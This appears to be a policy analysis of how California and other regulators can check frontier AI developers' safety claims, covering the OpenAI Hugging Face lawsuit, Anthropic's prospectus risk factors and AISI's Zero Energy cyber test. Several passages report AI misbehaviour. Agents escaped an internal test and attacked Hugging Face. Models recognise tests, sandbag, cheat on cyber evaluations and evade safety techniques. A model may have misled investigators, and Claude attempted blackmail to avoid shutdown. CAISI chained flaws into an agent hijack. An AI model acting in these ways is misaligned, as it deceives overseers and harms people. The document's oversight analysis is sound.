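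The older laws also offer broader remedies. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to monitor its models, test them in secure environments, return money it gained unfairly and give up related profits. The nuisance claim could succeed even if the judge found that OpenAI had made no false statements. But the state must show that the testing unreasonably interfered with the rights of a considerable number of people. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI would reply that it never encouraged anyone to attack Hugging Face.

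The fines could be small or very large. The state requests $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it has named two OpenAI organisations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000,$$

less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But if the court counted every misleading communication, as in the Johnson & Johnson case, the total could be hundreds of millions of dollars. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order that delays its research might still be more costly.

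### The 2025 agreement and the federal inquiry

In 2025 OpenAI needed the California attorney general's clearance to restructure its business, and in return it signed a binding agreement with the state that included security commitments. The commitments include keeping an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of every model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites reporting by POLITICO.

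One party generally can't rewrite a contract alone, so a contract removes the main weakness of SB 53 frameworks. The state also would only have to prove that OpenAI broke a promise, not that it made a false statement or intended to mislead anyone. If a model hadn't undergone the required review, the state could ask a judge to order one.

However, the commitment guarantees only a review process, and a committee could still reach a poor decision or rate a model inaccurately. The attorney general could obtain the agreement only because OpenAI wanted something from him. States rarely have such an opportunity, but they could create one by attaching similar terms to tax breaks, data centre permits or government purchases of AI. The November lawsuit includes no separate claim for breach of contract.

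The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies, and it reportedly sought records on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News. Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena shows only that officials want information, and the FTC has announced no finding against either company. But the inquiry could let the agency compare internal test results with public claims, which nobody else outside the companies can do.

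### Anthropic's prospectus and its risk reports

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The filing's risk section contains about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic also publishes reports about the same dangers for readers interested in safety. Its first Risk Report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy is meant to assess how far its systems pose catastrophic risks, given their abilities and the company's precautions.

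Investor filings and safety reports both describe serious harm that could come from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In filing extracts published in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic tells investors that its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. It says a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. Anthropic had examined much the same danger in a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, which considered whether Claude Opus 4 might insert hidden flaws or hold back on safety research. It judged the risk very low, but not completely negligible.

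The documents differ in emphasis mostly because they have different purposes. A risk report estimates how likely a disaster is with current models and safeguards. The prospectus describes what could happen to the business, usually without a probability. For example, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. It also warns that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reports. A disaster can be unlikely and still be too expensive to insure, so "very low" and "could be catastrophic" don't contradict each other.

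#### Doubts about the tests

The closest thing to a conflict concerns how well Anthropic can test its models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that a draft prospectus from September called models' awareness of being tested a "significant limitation" on assessing their safety. The October filing adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques and that Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". A risk report that called a model safe based on those same tests would look overconfident beside these warnings.

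Even that would probably not count as a legal inconsistency, because a company can honestly rate a risk as low while warning that its tests are imperfect. Anthropic has also discussed models' awareness of testing in its system cards, so it has not hidden the problem from safety readers. Anthropic would contradict itself if it told Cal OES that its tests reliably detect hidden misalignment. Outsiders couldn't check whether it had said so, and even the public version of the Risk Report has a redacted appendix.

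#### Warnings about things that have already happened

Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that models could resist shutdown or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". News reports disagree about whether it presents such behaviour only as a future danger. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* (International Business Times UK) says the company is not alleging that Claude behaves this way now. But *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* (International Business Times Australia) relays reports that the filing says some models have already shown self-preserving behaviour.

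Under securities law, a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent company over filings that made its privacy risks look hypothetical after it had discovered a serious flaw. Similarly, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* notes that some of the dangers Anthropic lists as possibilities match behaviour already reported in tests, including a 2025 attempt by a Claude 4 model to blackmail people it believed were going to shut it down.

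Anthropic would have a good defence even if the filing mentions only future behaviour. It published the blackmail result itself, so investors could easily find it. The model was also responding to a fictional scenario that researchers designed, whereas the prospectus warns of real harm to people and the business. The defence would be much weaker if Anthropic knew of a similar incident outside a test and had told no one.

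#### The charge of playing down the danger

The newsletter writer Zvi makes this charge partly because the filing mentions extinction only briefly and treats misalignment as mostly an ordinary engineering problem. People at Anthropic have been blunter outside the prospectus. Nolan reports that chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, has estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade.

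An investor could argue that "could pose" existential risks is a half-truth when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the chance is at least one in ten. *Omnicare* gives this argument some support. But Amodei's estimate is already public and concerns AI in general, not only Anthropic's models. Anthropic also tells investors that people at the company share the concern about existential risk. Zvi's criticism is therefore stronger as a complaint about tone than as a claim of securities fraud.

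A company can bury its most important warning among thousands of routine ones, so a long risk section doesn't answer the criticism. Anthropic could answer much of it by stating which dangers its own researchers consider most likely and citing the risk reports that support those judgements. Section 11 liability depends on what the registration statement says when it takes effect, so Anthropic had time after the October filing to make such changes before its shares went on sale.

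## Enforcement when the agency cannot check the figure

Few authorities have both the legal power to test a developer's model and the skill to do it. The European Commission can force a developer to give it access to a model, but it has little testing experience. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested dozens of models but has no legal right to access them. California's agencies have little testing power or skill, so they have to rely instead on tools such as auditors, whistleblowers and subpoenas.

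### What the agencies have

Cal OES, which receives California's confidential risk summaries, is mainly a disaster agency. The governor's budget for 2026–27 gives it $3 billion and 1,914 positions, but about $2.4 billion of the money goes to special programmes and grants (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). None of the nine divisions on the committee's list specialises in AI, though Cal OES employs at least one specialist, a researcher who helped write a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53.

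California's attorney general can demand records and sue. GovTech's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that his Department of Justice has asked for $4.3 million in one-time and continuing funds for new duties under SB 53. The department expects to spend about $250,000 a year of this on consultants. New York's office will not receive its first filings until 2027, so it has no track record yet.

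The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers, including compulsory evaluations. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission, but that includes lawyers, economists and policy specialists. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts has supported the office since June 2026. A third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have announced a compulsory test of any model.

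In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They found two security flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that the flaws were harmless. After more work, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time.

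AISI has the longest record. It grew out of a taskforce that received £100 million from the British government in 2023, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls AISI's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body. AISI, too, depends on developers' consent for access to unreleased models.

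### An independent check of OpenAI's rating

In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest tier. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave outside evidence for that rating.

Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. It has separate zones for corporate systems, network management and research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Each model started from a single computer with no login credentials, and AISI told it only to take control of the research zone's Windows systems.

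GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least

$$0.05^{1/12} \approx 78\%.$$

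OpenAI's definition of "Critical" covers novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The results fit that definition because both models did original security research during the test. But a mistake in the network's setup let them reach protected internal services without first breaking in. The network also had no human defenders and lacked some standard Windows protections. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

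To run this check, AISI needed versions of the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and outsiders can't get those versions without OpenAI's help. Testing the public product would have measured the safeguards along with the models' ability.

AISI also needed five months to design, build and secure the network, which the models solved the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A security company helped build the network and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review it. The median successful run cost only $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so all 23 runs probably cost about $7,000. California could easily pay for the runs, but it would struggle to build the network.

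Dangerous tests also need a secure facility. AISI kept Zero Energy off the internet. In an earlier cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI later changed its security. An agency that gets testing powers before it has a secure facility could cause the kind of incident it is trying to prevent.

### Why a failed test proves little

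Passing a hacking test fairly shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail because the tester did not try hard enough. Zero Energy was therefore well suited to confirming OpenAI's high rating, but it would have been much weaker evidence for a low one.

A model's test results can depend on its token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million, at least half would have failed. At 2.5 million, the budget used for the filed score of 8 hacking tasks in 100, the model would probably have failed every time and looked harmless.

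A developer can usually get better performance from its own model than an outside evaluator can. Its engineers know how the model behaves, have built tools for it and can train it further for a test. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and acknowledges that better software, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

The tester may also have the wrong version. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before the model's release and later received a newer version. AISI reports that the newer version was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated networks at the time. A regulator that had relied on the first test would have underestimated the model.

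Some models can also recognise a test or perform below their real ability, so a low score is weak evidence even if the tester did everything else well. Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability, so a tester has to read the records before treating a high score as genuine.

Outside testing is therefore better at disproving a low filed figure than at confirming it. If an agency gets 30 under the conditions the developer filed, it has good evidence against the developer's figure of 8. If it also gets 8, it has mostly learned that the developer reported its narrow test accurately.

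### Evaluators and who pays them

An independent evaluator can find out whether a developer ran its tests badly or filed only the most favorable result, if it can see the logs and repeat some of the runs. But the evaluator often depends on the developer for money and cooperation.

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is more than California's Department of Justice expects to spend on AI consultants in a year. The inquiry took six days instead of the planned two. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, including more than 70,000 messages. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI, TNW reports.

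California has begun to set rules for evaluators through two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organisations", with a deadline of 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

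On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws. He also asked for advice on requiring each frontier developer to host a designated verifier in its labs and have its filings independently verified, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). An on-site verifier could see the figure of 30 on the day the engineers got it. But the verifier would also work beside the developer's staff every day and might depend on that developer for most of its income.

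In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest once factories no longer chose or paid them. A state could do the same for AI by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on developers. It would also have to require developers to give evaluators computing credits, because developers that donate credits voluntarily can stop. Even then, an evaluator might be lenient with a company that could hire it for other work.

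### Insiders, records and signatures

A whistleblower can reveal a hidden figure of 30 without any test, much as a Volkswagen employee told California about the company's emissions software. But late amendments narrowed the group of employees that SB 53 protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A finance employee who noticed that figure in an investor presentation would fall outside the group and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

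Paying whistleblowers could encourage more people to come forward. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward. Even if it paid 30% of its maximum penalty for one violation, the whistleblower would receive $300,000, which may not compensate an AI researcher for a lost career. A reward would not help if the developer had never run the larger test, because there would be no result to report.

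If every agency asks for the model version, score, token budget and number of attempts, officials can spot conflicts between a developer's filings at different agencies without help from engineers. But the developer's lawyers may copy one paragraph into three filings, and then three agencies would have the same score without any of them having confirmed it.

Subpoenas can uncover results that a developer recorded and left out. They work best if the law already requires developers to keep their test logs, which SB 53 doesn't clearly do. Otherwise an investigator may find records of the 8 but not the 30. Developers can also respond slowly or with heavy redactions, as California says OpenAI did, and one incident can produce a lot to read, like the 70,000 messages in METR's inquiry. California's Evidence Code lets a judge or jury hold the wilful suppression of evidence against a party, but that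 doesn't cover logs a company deleted innocently or never made.

A named officer who must certify a filing has a reason to ask questions before signing. Since 2002, American law has required officers to certify public companies' financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one carries up to 20 years in prison. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under that law. His former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but he denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

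An AI law could make ignorance a weaker excuse by having the officer certify what they did to check the figure. For example, the officer might have to swear that they asked every testing team for its highest score and reported the answer. An officer who swore this without asking would be making a false statement about their own conduct, which is much easier to prove than what they knew about the model. The rule would still fail if a team lied to the officer.

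### Making the developer prove it

An agency that can't disprove a claim can ask the developer to prove it, as the EU does when a company disputes the systemic-risk label. This exposes claims with little evidence behind them, but the agency still needs people who can judge the evidence.

It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a developer claims that its model would break into a network like Zero Energy in fewer than 1% of attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need $n$ independent failures in a row, where

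$$0.99^n \le 0.05,$$

which means at least 299. At $168 each, the runs would cost about $50,000, a small sum for a frontier developer. But they would show only that the model fails with those tools and that budget. The developer would also have to explain why nobody could do much better. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments in 2024, and they get harder to make as models improve.

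If the developer provides no evidence, the agency can assume the worst. This doesn't detect anything, but it removes the benefit of leaving a box blank. The assumption has to be realistic, because treating every untested model as equal to Astra would burden developers of much weaker ones. The agency could instead use the highest score recorded for a model trained with similar computing power, though that might be too low if the developer has found a much better way to train models.

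Assuming the worst also has little effect under a law like SB 53, which doesn't require safeguards when a model scores high. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a developer doesn't have to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk it has identified itself. Blum's work on banks suggests requiring basic safeguards for every model, which would fill part of that gap.

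### Checking afterwards or approving first

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues defend it in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that early rules may lock in poor methods because AI changes quickly, while waiting leaves the public exposed. The law therefore lets developers, which have most of the expertise, choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government checks what they say. The resulting information can then guide stricter rules. They also accept that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

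ARI objects that SB 53 has no mechanism for checking whether companies keep their commitments, and no standards for what those commitments should be. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, although society depends on them to do both. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs.

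Newsom has moved towards the second camp. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down. Several of the largest developers had fiercely opposed the bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). But his November 2026 proposals, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

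The two approaches differ mainly in who bears the risk while the agency is checking. Under SB 53, the developer can sell the model in the meantime, so the public bears the risk that the figure of 8 is wrong. Under an approval system, the developer has to wait for the check before selling it.

If a model would earn $5 million a day, a five-month delay while an agency built a new Zero Energy would cost the developer about $750 million in sales. With the network already built, GPT-6 Astra's median run took less than two days. An approval system would therefore need to have its tests ready before the models arrive, and replace those tests when models start solving them easily.

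Developers can also object that approval would require them to give outsiders access to unreleased models with the safeguards off, and that those outsiders might leak the models or have them stolen. Testing on the developer's premises reduces that risk but makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer. Keeping the results confidential protects trade secrets and hides methods from attackers, but it also prevents the public from judging the evaluator's work.

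Industry capture is a concern in both systems. An approval is valuable, so companies have a strong reason to influence how the agency tests, and the few people who understand frontier models often move between government and industry. Contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI. Such moves are a reason for conflict-of-interest rules, though they aren't evidence of bias and Cal OES badly needs the expertise. Under voluntary testing, companies also have influence because a developer that dislikes AISI's findings could refuse to provide its next model. A legal right of access would remove that threat.

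Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test, which is one reason to check models during development, as Newsom proposes. Because a model's failure on a test proves little, an agency that approved a model for scoring only 8 would be endorsing a doubtful figure. It could approve the model more safely if the developer showed that its safeguards would be adequate for a model that scored 30.
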